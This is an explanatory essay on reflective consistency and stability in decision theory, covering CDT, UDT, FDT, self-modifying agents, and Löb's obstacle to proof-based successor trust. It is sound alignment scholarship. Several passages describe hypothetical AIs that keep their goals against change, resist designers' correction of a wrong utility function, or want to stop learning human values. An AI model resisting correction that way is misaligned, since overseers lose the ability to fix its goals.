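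Suppose the newcomer runs CDT and will defect. If a TDT agent cooperates, any TDT opponent will also cooperate, so the agent expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, it gets 1, because any TDT opponent will defect too. It therefore cooperates, and the newcomer gets 6, whereas a newcomer running TDT would have cooperated and got 5. So a user who follows TDT should submit a CDT agent. If she had to play in person and the stakes were high enough, she should rewrite herself to stop using TDT.

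Yudkowsky replied that the case could be ruled out because the TDT agents respond to how the newcomer's decision depends on theirs, not just to the decision itself. This defends the claim as he had stated it, but it also means that TDT is consistent only relative to a class of problems, and critics can dispute which problems belong in that class.

### Agents who value their own rule

An agent can also pass Yudkowsky's test because she is attached to her rule. He imagines a causal agent who regards clear thinking as sacred and treats the million dollars as a bribe. She would refuse to become a one-boxer even if she could switch before the prediction, and she feels no regret. Yudkowsky calls her trivially consistent, because she assigns so much utility to following her algorithm that no outcome could make up for abandoning it. To exclude her, he considers only agents who value an algorithm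 for its results.

Yudkowsky sees a similar attachment in Gibbard and Harper's discussion of the transparent boxes. They call it absurd to leave a visible $1,000 behind, and take this as a reason to reject the argument that one-boxers end up rich. Yudkowsky objects that people can never change theories if they judge every new theory by whether its individual choices look sensible under their current one. He argues that they should use their current beliefs to predict what users of the new theory would receive.

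His example is Abby, who has a fault in her brain that makes her take the alphabetically first option whenever there are exactly four. Suppose someone offers her these gambles:

- a fifty percent chance of $1,000
- a ninety percent chance of $10,000
- a ten percent chance of $10
- an eight percent chance of $100

She takes the last, because "eight" comes first in the alphabet, and the choice seems sensible to her. But when she compares her algorithm with one that takes the ninety percent chance, she is considering only two options, so the fault has no effect and she can see that the other algorithm would make her about $9,000 richer on average. She could then repair herself, though presumably not if she had to choose among exactly four algorithms. Yudkowsky allows that she might instead conclude that it is better to be someone who takes the ninety percent chance, but still irrational to take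 it.

### Dynamic inconsistency without the wish

Yudkowsky claims that every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent, because such an agent wishes that her future algorithm would make a different decision. Taken literally, this is false of naive choosers. In the earlier example, a person on Thursday prefers Saturday's treat to Friday's, but on Friday she prefers the treat in front of her. If she is naive, she expects on Thursday that she will wait, so she sees nothing wrong with her algorithm and doesn't wish for another. On Friday she eats the treat and is content with that too.

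A sophisticated chooser with the same preferences foresees on Thursday that she will not wait, and wishes she discounted the future differently. This makes her reflectively inconsistent. The naive chooser does not count as reflectively inconsistent, but only because she understands herself less well.

Yudkowsky's fuller argument assumes the foresight that the naive chooser lacks:

1. At seven o'clock an agent decides to do A at nine. At eight she decides to do B instead.
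2. The outcomes of A and B differ in utility, and neither depends on when she decides.
3. Let her consider the whole problem at six. If A has the better outcome, she would do better with an algorithm that still chooses A at eight. If B does, she would do better with one that already chooses B at seven.
4. Either way, she prefers another algorithm to her own.

Step 3 works only if she can predict both of her decisions. We can save Yudkowsky's claim by reading "wishes" as "would wish if she foresaw her own choices", but then the test no longer depends on what she actually wants. He also limits the argument to agents who learn nothing new between the two decisions. This seems to exclude the two-penny Allais agent, who learns from the first roll that the game will continue.

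Yudkowsky then suggests calling an agent dynamically inconsistent if she is reflectively inconsistent in this way on a time-invariant problem. Under that definition, his claim is true by stipulation and implies nothing about reversals in Strotz's sense. As he points out, the converse fails in any case, because the Alphabetical Box makes a dynamically consistent agent wish for another algorithm.

### "Unstable under reflection" and "not self-recommending"

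*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) applies a similar test to a CDT agent who is about to be copied and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against her copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. If she still follows CDT after the copying, both will defect and she will get 1. If she first rewrites herself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and she will get 2, so CDT recommends that she stop following it before she is copied.

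Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection" or "not self-recommending", terms they credit to Skyrms and Meacham. Both labels fit CDT equally well, but they are not equivalent. Instability under reflection concerns what an agent would do if she could rewrite herself, whereas self-recommendation, as Meacham defines it, concerns how a rule ranks strategies, whether or not agents can change the rule they use.

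A self-recommending rule may also permit its user to switch to a rival rule, as a satisficer's rule might. Self-recommendation therefore does not guarantee that she will keep deciding as she does. Meacham's definition also does not count every reason to rewrite oneself against a rule. An agent who expects her values to change might rewrite herself to prevent it, but Meacham considers only agents who expect their utilities to stay the same.

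The equation also leaves out the perspective from which we judge the rule. Suppose the agent has one chance to rewrite herself before the copying and another after it. Under CDT, she should become a cooperator at the first chance. If she misses it, she should keep her rule at the second, since changing it would no longer change the copy. She is therefore unstable before the copying and stable after it, though her preferences don't change.

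### The rule that CDT would choose

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a machine that began with CDT would not correct the theory's faults by itself. Under CDT, a machine that can rewrite itself at time t should make itself act from then on in whatever way would have been best, judged by causal effects as of t. The successor takes one box if the Predictor examines it after t, because the rewrite can affect that prediction. It takes both boxes if the Predictor examined the machine before t, even if it does not encounter the boxes until years later.

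This corrects part of Yudkowsky's account. He describes a resolute causal agent, Reena, who expects to meet Newcomb-like problems and turns herself into Gloria by resolving to do what Gloria would do in all of them. But Reena has a causal reason to follow Gloria only where her resolution can still influence the prediction. In an earlier post, Yudkowsky was more cautious, writing that CDT would turn into "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

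Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the defect with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He is risk-averse, so he will release the virus only if he becomes confident that the AI will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would never pay.

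If the AI could be relied on to make this change, the researcher would work that out from the original code and not release the virus. But the AI, following CDT, treats his prediction as independent of what it does now. If he expects it to refuse, the rewrite is unnecessary. If he expects it to pay, he will release the virus anyway, and the rewrite would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. So the AI doesn't rewrite itself, and in some versions it would pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The researcher predicts that the AI will keep its original code, and he releases the virus.

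An earlier rewrite would not help if the original code already existed by then. The AI would still regard the reasoning that the researcher reconstructs from that code as causally separate from its own decision. The successor would have no reason to correct the fault later, because it would keep judging everything by the causal effects as they stood at t. It can therefore meet its own standard and still do badly by Soares and Fallenstein's. They conclude that giving a machine the right preferences is not enough, because how it evaluates hypothetical choices also determines what it will become.

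### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

The agents discussed so far could foresee their problems, but the agent in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) learns of hers only after it has begun. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict her choices, tells her that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. The offer will never be repeated.

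Paying now will gain her nothing. But before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

while being someone who would refuse was worth nothing. If she had known of the game, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused to pay. She had no chance to do so, because she first hears of the game when the coin has already landed.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the agent should refuse to pay under both CDT and EDT, and TDT's answer seems undefined. TDT has difficulty here because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. She may regard her choice as the output of a computation that Omega's prediction also reflects, but that prediction could bring her money only if the coin had landed heads. If she gives heads a probability of zero, the $10,000 adds nothing to her expected payoff.

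The computer engineer Wei Dai avoided this step in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced what became updateless decision theory (UDT). He describes an agent as a program S that receives an input X, consisting of its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The agent cares about how certain other programs run, including one that represents its world. For each possible Y, it considers what would happen in all of those programs if S returned Y on input X, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. Its observations never lead it to set the probability of a world to zero.

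Dai represents the mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100 and Omega asks for the money on heads instead of tails. If Omega predicts perfectly, the results are as follows:

| What S returns when asked for $100 | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is again $4,950, so UDT pays. UDT can still learn from experience, because it can return different outputs for different inputs. In another of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. It scores best by returning the proportion of red balls left, as a Bayesian would. UDT closely resembles Meacham's cohesive theory, which chooses the strategy that looked best from the agent's initial standpoint.

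Whether someone who refuses to pay is reflectively inconsistent depends on when we evaluate her preferences. Before the toss, she would want to be someone who pays, but after the coin lands tails, she has nothing to regret. She had never heard of the game, so she may never have had the earlier preference. Calling her inconsistent therefore relies on what she would have preferred from a standpoint she may never have occupied.

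Yudkowsky's restriction to decision-determined problems does not clearly cover her case either. It allows a mechanism to refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces, but if the coin lands heads, Omega's payment depends on a decision she never faces. UDT therefore needs a broader notion of a fair problem that lets payoffs depend on what she would have done in branches that did not occur.

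Critics can exploit this wider notion. A commenter on Nesov's post proposed another honest being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega. Planning to pay Omega is better only if

(1 − p) × 4,950 > p × 10,000

or p is below about 33%. One reply was that the agent now knows that she has met Omega, so she can ignore No-mega. Another commenter objected that an updateless agent was not supposed to use such knowledge. A defender answered that the policy should reflect how likely each meeting was at the outset, and that she had no particular reason to expect No-mega. UDT's advice thus depends on the probabilities from which it starts, and agents with different starting points can disagree about whether to pay.

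A symmetric version of the mugging avoids some of this dependence. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result. However the coin lands, an agent who would pay after either result gains $9,900, while one who would refuse after either gets nothing.

Choosing a policy before updating does not solve Retro Blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that chose among policies would refuse ordinary blackmail, where its policy can influence the blackmailer, but would still give in to the researcher who holds its original code. UDT adds TDT's idea that identical computations must have identical outputs. Applying this idea requires saying what would be true if a computation had an output that it does not have. Soares and Fallenstein report that nobody had a fully satisfactory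 theory of such "logical counterfactuals".

### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares restate these ideas as functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent asks which output of her decision function would yield the best outcome. Their preferred version, like UDT, selects a policy rather than a single act. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent who follows this version takes only box B, even when she can see that it is full.

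Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this choice partly on the grounds that a correct decision theory should "endorse its own use", which CDT does not do. They report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this consequence and hold that temporal inconsistency can be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses. They do not specify whether a theory must prefer itself to every rival to endorse its own use, or need only permit that use.

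They use "reflectively inconsistent" to describe an agent's unstable beliefs rather than its wish for a different algorithm. In the Death in Damascus problem, they apply the term to the belief states of Carl, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT), because whichever city he expects to be in, CDT recommends going to the other. Ratifiability tests for this instability.

An agent can satisfy one definition but not the other. In their version, fleeing costs $1,000 and Death predicts perfectly. If Carl flees about half the time, he would do better with an algorithm that always stays, so he fails by the 2010 definition as well. If fleeing costs nothing, his beliefs are just as unstable, but no other algorithm would do better, so he has no reason to wish for one.

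Yudkowsky and Soares again restrict the comparison to "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They have found no intuitively fair problem in which a rival does better than FDT, but they acknowledge that they cannot define fairness precisely. They illustrate the difficulty with a game that punishes any player who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while other agents may win. The rules refer only to what the player and the copy do, yet they seem rigged against her. One could instead compare her result with that of Carl, a CDT agent, in a game that contains a copy of Carl, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to convert problems like this.

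They also consider building the reflective test into the decision rule. The agent would ask how well she would do with each of several other decision functions, and then imitate the best. In Newcomb's problem, she would have to imagine that the Predictor expects her to behave like the function she is evaluating. That requires working out what would follow if her own function had a different output, which is the same unsolved problem that FDT has.

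### Updating and consistency in recent work

UDT gives up ordinary updating so that later choices match the best initial policy. In much of economics, by contrast, updating and consistency go together. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that an agent is dynamically consistent, in the paper's sense, if and only if we can represent her as a Bayesian who updates using her own, possibly mistaken, view of how signals arise. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) likewise notes that a Bayesian's choices are dynamically consistent in any decision problem in its framework. It contrasts her with someone who follows a minimax rule, which guards against the worst case. We can represent this person as starting from a "least favourable" prior, but that prior changes with the decision problem.

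These results do not refute the case for UDT, because in such models what an agent receives after one signal does not depend on what she would have done after another. The best overall plan therefore consists of the best response to each signal. In counterfactual mugging, her reward after heads does depend on her policy for tails, so a Bayesian who updates on tails can reject a plan that was best at the outset.

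*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) instead explores keeping CDT and changing the agent's beliefs about where she is. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating her. When it asks her for $100, she cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, paying causes the real person to receive $10,000. A CDT agent who cares about the real person's money may therefore pay.

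The result depends on how she assigns those credences. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails and, after heads, gives her $100 if it predicted that she would pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of −$0.50. If Omega runs two simulations and she divides her credence equally among the three possibilities, she is two-thirds confident that she is a simulation. If she also credits each simulation with causing the full $100, paying appears to be worth 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101, or about $33. She would therefore pay and lose money over many games. For CDT to recover the best initial policy, her beliefs about where she is must correct for this double counting.

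## Reflective stability: approving of a like-minded successor and building no other

Yudkowsky's 2010 definition concerns which decision algorithm an agent would wish for. His later entries for the online encyclopedia Arbital concern what an agent would build and distinguish reflective consistency from reflective stability. A summary in *Vingean reflection* calls a decision system reflectively consistent if it can approve of itself or similar systems, even if it would also approve of different ones. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some regard if it will build only successors that think as it does in that regard.

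An agent is reflectively consistent if at least one of the successors it could build and would approve of is like-minded, and reflectively stable if all of them are.

### A satisficer's choice of successor

Suppose a satisficer accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 50. It can build another satisficer, with an expected utility of 55, or a maximizer, with an expected utility of 90. It may build either, because both meet the threshold and its rule doesn't favor higher utilities above the threshold or successors that resemble it. The satisficer is reflectively consistent because it approves of building another satisficer, but it is not reflectively stable because it also approves of building the maximizer.

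Other numbers give other verdicts:

| Threshold | Satisficing successor | Maximizing successor | She approves of | Consistent? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 90 | both | Yes | No |
| 60 | 55 | 90 | the maximizer | No | No |
| 50 | 55 | 40 | the satisficer | Yes | Yes |
| 95 | 55 | 90 | neither | No | Trivially |

A maximizer could be worth less than a satisficer, as in the third row, if other people punished agents for being maximizers. In the last row the agent builds nothing, so she never builds an unlike successor and meets the literal definition of stability. If an agent approves of at least one successor, stability implies consistency.

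A commenter on the blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* devised a game that works like the second row. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. She tosses a coin, and if she loses she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9 paperclips and, if she declines them, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her prospects are:

- Remain a satisficer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5
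- Become a maximizer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Sally can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer, so she does. The post *not all non maximisers become maximisers* denies that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, because in some situations they would rather become maximizers. Yudkowsky calls them consistent, but Sally's case shows that they do not always approve of another satisficer. They are consistent when a satisficing successor is good enough, but not when only a different kind of successor would be.

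Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she chose a whole strategy before the toss, as an updateless agent does. She could then plan to decline the 9 paperclips and so reach her target while remaining a satisficer.

Some commenters instead used "satisficer" to mean an agent who maximizes a utility function that stops rising at 9 paperclips. To her, 10 paperclips are worth no more than 9, so both of Sally's prospects are worth 8.5 and she has no reason to change. The post's author replied that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. He and his main critic then agreed that they were arguing about what "satisficer" means.

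### How self-recommendation compares

Self-recommendation resembles reflective consistency, which is weaker than reflective stability, because a self-recommending rule may also permit rival rules. For example, a rule that permits every option would let its user build any successor.

Expected utility theory comes much closer to stability. In the setting that Pettigrew and colleagues studied, an agent who judges by the theory could approve of a successor that violates it only if every violation occurs in a problem to which she assigns zero credence.

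*Vingean reflection* also contains a third wording, on which an agent is reflectively stable if the way it wants thinking to occur is the way it thinks now. This leaves the satisficer's case unclear, because she is content to think as she does but would be equally content to think in other ways. Yudkowsky's entry on stability resolves this by adding that the agent must find it unacceptable not to think as it does.

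### Stable in some regard

An agent can keep one feature while changing another. The causal agent who patches her rule at nine o'clock is stable in her utility function but not in her decision rule. The satisficer can be unstable in both. If she wants paperclips, she may approve of a successor that cares only about staples, as long as she expects it to produce enough paperclips as a side effect.

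An agent can also be stable in her prior, the credences she starts with before she has any evidence. This does not require her successors to share her present beliefs. Yudkowsky (2016) writes in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* that a Bayesian wants copies of herself to have the same prior or an updated version of it.

These features can depend on one another. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) think it generally implausible that a desirable property will persist on its own, because an argument that it will persist relies on other properties of the agent, which must persist too. For example, an agent might keep her goal because she foresees what a successor with a different goal would do. If she stopped making such predictions, we could no longer rely on her to protect the goal.

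Stability also depends on what the agent stands to gain by changing its goal. Yudkowsky's standard example of an agent with a stable goal is a paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only to make paperclips and so builds only other paperclip maximizers. But suppose it expects to make a thousand paperclips, and someone credibly offers it a million to become a staple maximizer. It should accept, because the change produces more paperclips, so its goal is stable only when nobody rewards it for giving the goal up.

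### Settings that do not correct themselves

Yudkowsky uses the term "reflectively consistent degree of freedom" for a feature that can take several forms in a self-modifying AI, where an AI with any one of those forms would want to keep it. Goals are the main example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and does not want them. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become an agent that cares about anything other than paperclips. Their goals are different, but neither has a reason to adopt the other's.

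The term "reflectively consistent degree of freedom" contains the word "consistent", but its definition describes stability. An AI with one version of the feature will, other things being equal, choose only designs that share it. Satisficing with a threshold of 50, as in the example, meets the weaker condition of approving of a like-minded successor. It would not qualify as a degree of freedom by this definition, because the satisficer may become a maximizer.

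If an AI merely permits its present setting, designers cannot count on it to correct a bad one. Only the stronger condition supports the further prediction that the setting will last.

Writers on "tiling", the persistence of an agent's properties through self-modification, also move between the two conditions. The project description *seeking collaborators* uses "tiling" as another name for reflective consistency, but defines it as a guarantee that self-modifications will leave certain properties unchanged, which is closer to stability. Demski and colleagues require only that an agent not be motivated to change the properties. They prove that a version of UDT that optimises its whole policy never strictly prefers a policy involving self-modification, assuming that policies with the same outward behaviour are equally good. The agent may still be indifferent between modifying itself and not,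 so their theorem establishes something like consistency.

Yudkowsky contrasts these settings with faults that a self-improving AI would probably correct without special effort. If it misunderstands general relativity, loses to humans at poker or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, it has a reason to fix that whatever its goal is. Wanting paperclips is not a fault by the AI's own standard, so more intelligence would not remove it.

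He thinks the same may be true of decision theories. An agent using CDT would replace it with a successor, "son of CDT", which seems to be reflectively stable, as does UDT. He gives this as one reason why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, studies decision theory rather than computer vision.

Priors may also contain lasting faults. In Pascal's mugging, someone extracts resources from an agent by promising a payoff so vast that it outweighs its tiny probability. A Bayesian whose prior makes her vulnerable to this would not necessarily see the vulnerability as a fault.

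### Choosing the settings or deferring to people

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's entry, agreed that such settings will not correct themselves. He described two ways to get them right. Designers could work out the correct settings and build a reflectively consistent system with them. Alternatively, they could build a system that defers to human judgments, or to the judgments humans would reach after reflection. This second system would start with a provisional prior and decision theory, and might later adopt the ones humans would endorse.

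Christiano favoured deference, because designers already need techniques that make an AI defer to human values and he expected the same techniques to work for priors and decision theories. He was not convinced that the provisional settings would lead to catastrophe first, and problems such as blackmail and Pascal's mugging did not seem to him to arise for the kind of system he had in mind.

A reply in the discussion of Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* objected that deference may only move the problem into the AI's model of the humans. Suppose a designer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging gives an AI a prior and a utility function that seem to fit how people behave. The AI acts reasonably in training, but once it is powerful enough, a tiny chance of a vast payoff leads it to do something bizarre. An AI that learns to predict human approval might settle on much the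 same prior and utility function, because they summarise most human judgments compactly. It might then fail in the same case.

The respondent also thought Christiano was imagining a superintelligence that predicts people very accurately, with a separate mechanism to catch its errors. Christiano replied that he was not imagining a superintelligence and that he was just as confident about existing machine learning systems.

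In Yudkowsky's terms, Christiano's system is deliberately unstable in its prior and decision theory. It still needs to be stable in its deference, at least until it has adopted the right prior and decision theory, because a successor that stopped deferring before then would keep the ones it had.

### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

Everitt and colleagues turn the argument about Gandhi's pill into a theorem, which holds for one kind of agent and fails for two others. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and also the policy, or the utility function, that it will use at the next step. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, discounted by a constant factor γ for each step into the future.

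The agents differ in how they evaluate a change to themselves:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but evaluates the future as if its current policy would go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and takes into account that its new policy will choose its later actions.

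Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it type a command in place of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. In a simplified version with numbers, let γ be 0.9, so that a constant utility of c per step adds up to 10c, and suppose that good play yields an average of 0.6 per step. After the change, the program's utility would be the same however it played, and its play would yield only 0.1 per step by its original function. Suppose also that it can make one last good move as it changes itself.

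| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic program makes the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that always choosing the constant function is optimal for such an agent, because no policy has a higher value than one that scores 1 at every step. The ignorant program is indifferent to the change, so it might damage itself by accident. They prove that this indifference holds generally under their assumptions. The realistic program keeps its utility function because it predicts that it would play worse without it.

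### What the theorem preserves

Write π₁ for a realistic agent's initial policy, πₜ for the policy it is using at step t, and Q₁ for expected utility as measured by the initial utility function, with the effects of self-modification included. If π₁ is optimal, then after every history h that the agent can actually reach,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

The later policy's choice is thus exactly as good, by the original standard, as the choice that the initial policy would have made.

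To prove this, suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act suboptimally after some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, adopting this policy would lower its expected utility. An optimal agent therefore picks a policy that acts optimally at the next step. The same reasoning applies to that policy's choice of successor, and so on at each later step.

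The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour stays optimal as judged by its initial utility function, but its design can still change. The agent may rewrite itself to run faster, or to break ties between equally good actions differently. It may also adopt a policy under which it would act badly after histories it will never reach.

It may even change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that, where an agent cannot modify itself, any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns maximum utility to following that policy. The chess program could therefore replace its goal of winning with the goal of making the moves that its best policy prescribes, and it would play just as well. They conclude that a realistic agent "will not self-modify", which is stronger than what they prove.

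Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proved an earlier result that comes closer to reflective consistency. It showed that an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement will keep the policy it has. Everitt and colleagues point out that this establishes only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, and that the result also holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant chess program can approve of staying as it is, but it can equally approve of ruining itself, much as the satisficer approves of both successors. The theorem for realistic agents covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties, so it establishes stability in how well the agent acts.

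None of this conflicts with the causal agent who patches her rule before the Predictor examines her. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations depend on its actions in the world and not on how it modifies itself, and Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program. A Predictor who examines the agent's decision rule and fills the boxes accordingly violates both assumptions.

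Even where the theorem applies, its result may be unwelcome. An agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct the error. An agent may also switch off random exploration because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run, even though it can reveal that the agent's picture of the world is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues describe a further difficulty that bears on Christiano's proposal. A realistic agent that learns what people value by letting its utility function change will want to stop learning, because its current function implies that it would pursue the wrong things under later ones. A system that defers to people might avoid this if its goal from the start were to do what they would endorse, and it learned only what that is. Its beliefs about the right settings could then change while its goal stayed the same.

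## Proof-based trust in a successor and Löb's theorem

The realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe keeps its goal because it can work out how each possible successor would act. A builder cannot do this in detail for a successor more intelligent than itself. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its exact moves, but Arbital explains that they had good reason to believe it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations. Arbital calls such reasoning "Vingean reflection". In *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) aim to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

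Proof is the strictest standard a builder could apply to its successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff adopted it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), where they studied an agent that acts only when it can prove the act will achieve its goal. They wanted such an agent to approve of building others like itself. In *Tiling agents theory*, Yudkowsky compares a line of very similar successors to repeating tiles on a plane. The most direct design for a proof-based agent fails to tile because of Löb's theorem, which limits what formal systems can prove about themselves.

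### What the builder must prove

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Let T be the builder's system. T ⊢ φ means that T proves the statement φ, and □φ is the statement, in T's language, that a proof of φ in T exists.

If the builder is considering whether to press a button, it needs a proof about what the button does. If it is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule and reasons in the same system, it needs a longer argument:

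1. The builder reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will perform an act only after finding a proof in T that the act achieves the goal.
2. The builder can't tell which act this will be, so it reasons about all of them. For every act a, if the successor does a, then □(a achieves the goal).
3. It adds a principle about proofs. For every act a, if □(a achieves the goal), then a achieves the goal.
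4. It concludes that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

Step 3 requires T to prove that its own theorems about the goal are true. LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines trust between such agents in these terms, so that one agent trusts later ones if it can formally prove that their conclusions will be true.

The argument leaves out what happens if the successor finds no proof and does nothing. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, fill this gap with a design that closely resembles the "Gödel machine" of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their agent has a fallback act, such as doing nothing, and an intelligent component that suggests something better. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the suggested act has at least as much expected utility as the fallback.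 To approve a successor with the same design, the builder must prove three things:

- The value of building the successor is the average value of what the successor will do, over everything it might observe.
- If the successor always used its fallback, the result would be at least as good as the builder's own fallback.
- The successor's act will always be at least as good as its fallback.

The first two depend on the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that the builder can prove them. The third depends on the design. The successor will either use its fallback or follow a suggestion that T proves is at least as good, so the builder again has to show that what T proves is true. The first agent's designers relied on the same assumption when they judged it safe to run. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify a successor with the argument its designers used to justify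 the agent.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system cannot usefully vouch for itself in this way. In words, if a system proves that a statement is true provided that the system proves it, then the system already proves the statement. In symbols:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The theorem applies to any system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, including Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard theory of sets. The proof uses three facts about provability in such systems:

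- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- Axiom K: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Axiom 4: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also uses a method of Gödel's for constructing sentences that refer to their own provability. Suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then:

1. Construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", so that T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. By necessitation and axiom K, T ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ).
3. Applying axiom K again gives T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
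4. By axiom 4, □ψ already implies □□ψ, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
5. Together with the supposition that T ⊢ □φ → φ, this gives T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
6. By line 1, this is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ. By necessitation, T ⊢ □ψ.
7. Lines 5 and 6 together give T ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, if T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 expresses T's consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem already shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

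A consistent T does prove □φ → φ when it proves φ, but then the builder has reached the conclusion on its own and doesn't need to trust the successor. A successor is useful because it will reach conclusions that the builder has not, and T doesn't guarantee that those conclusions are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

Adding the guarantee to the system makes matters worse. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the builder could then prove that every act the successor could perform is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The builder would therefore approve the successor, however badly the successor might act.

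The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* gives the example of a series of agents that reason in PA and can each continue, quit or explode. Each agent goes through pairs of an act and a utility, from the highest utility down, and performs the first act it can prove is worth at least the paired utility. Ideally, every agent would continue. But an agent may be unable to trust its successor if the successor considers exploding first. The agent would have to prove that its successor will find no proof in favour of exploding. PA cannot prove this, because an inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof in PA that PA fails to prove some statement would also prove that PA is consistent.

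Löb's argument applies to knowledge and belief as well as proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reads □ as "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". Standard logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. One standard logic of belief, KD45, includes the axiom that an agent does not believe contradictions. These logics also include the three facts that Löb's proof uses, so they become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about her own knowledge or beliefs. The paper claims that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics, and it offers two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

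### Counting down from five

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a system from proving that a weaker one is reliable. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement φ, the axiom that if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. Each system can then prove these statements about the one below it, though it can't prove all of them about itself. Fallenstein and Soares, who take this approach from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, note that every system in the series is consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a certain very large infinite set, which mathematicians usually assume when they prove ZFC consistent.

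Suppose that the first agent reasons in T₅:

| Agent | Its system | Successor it can approve | Rewrites left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T₅ | One that uses T₄ | 5 |
| Second | T₄ | One that uses T₃ | 4 |
| Third | T₃ | One that uses T₂ | 3 |
| Fourth | T₂ | One that uses T₁ | 2 |
| Fifth | T₁ | One that uses T₀ | 1 |
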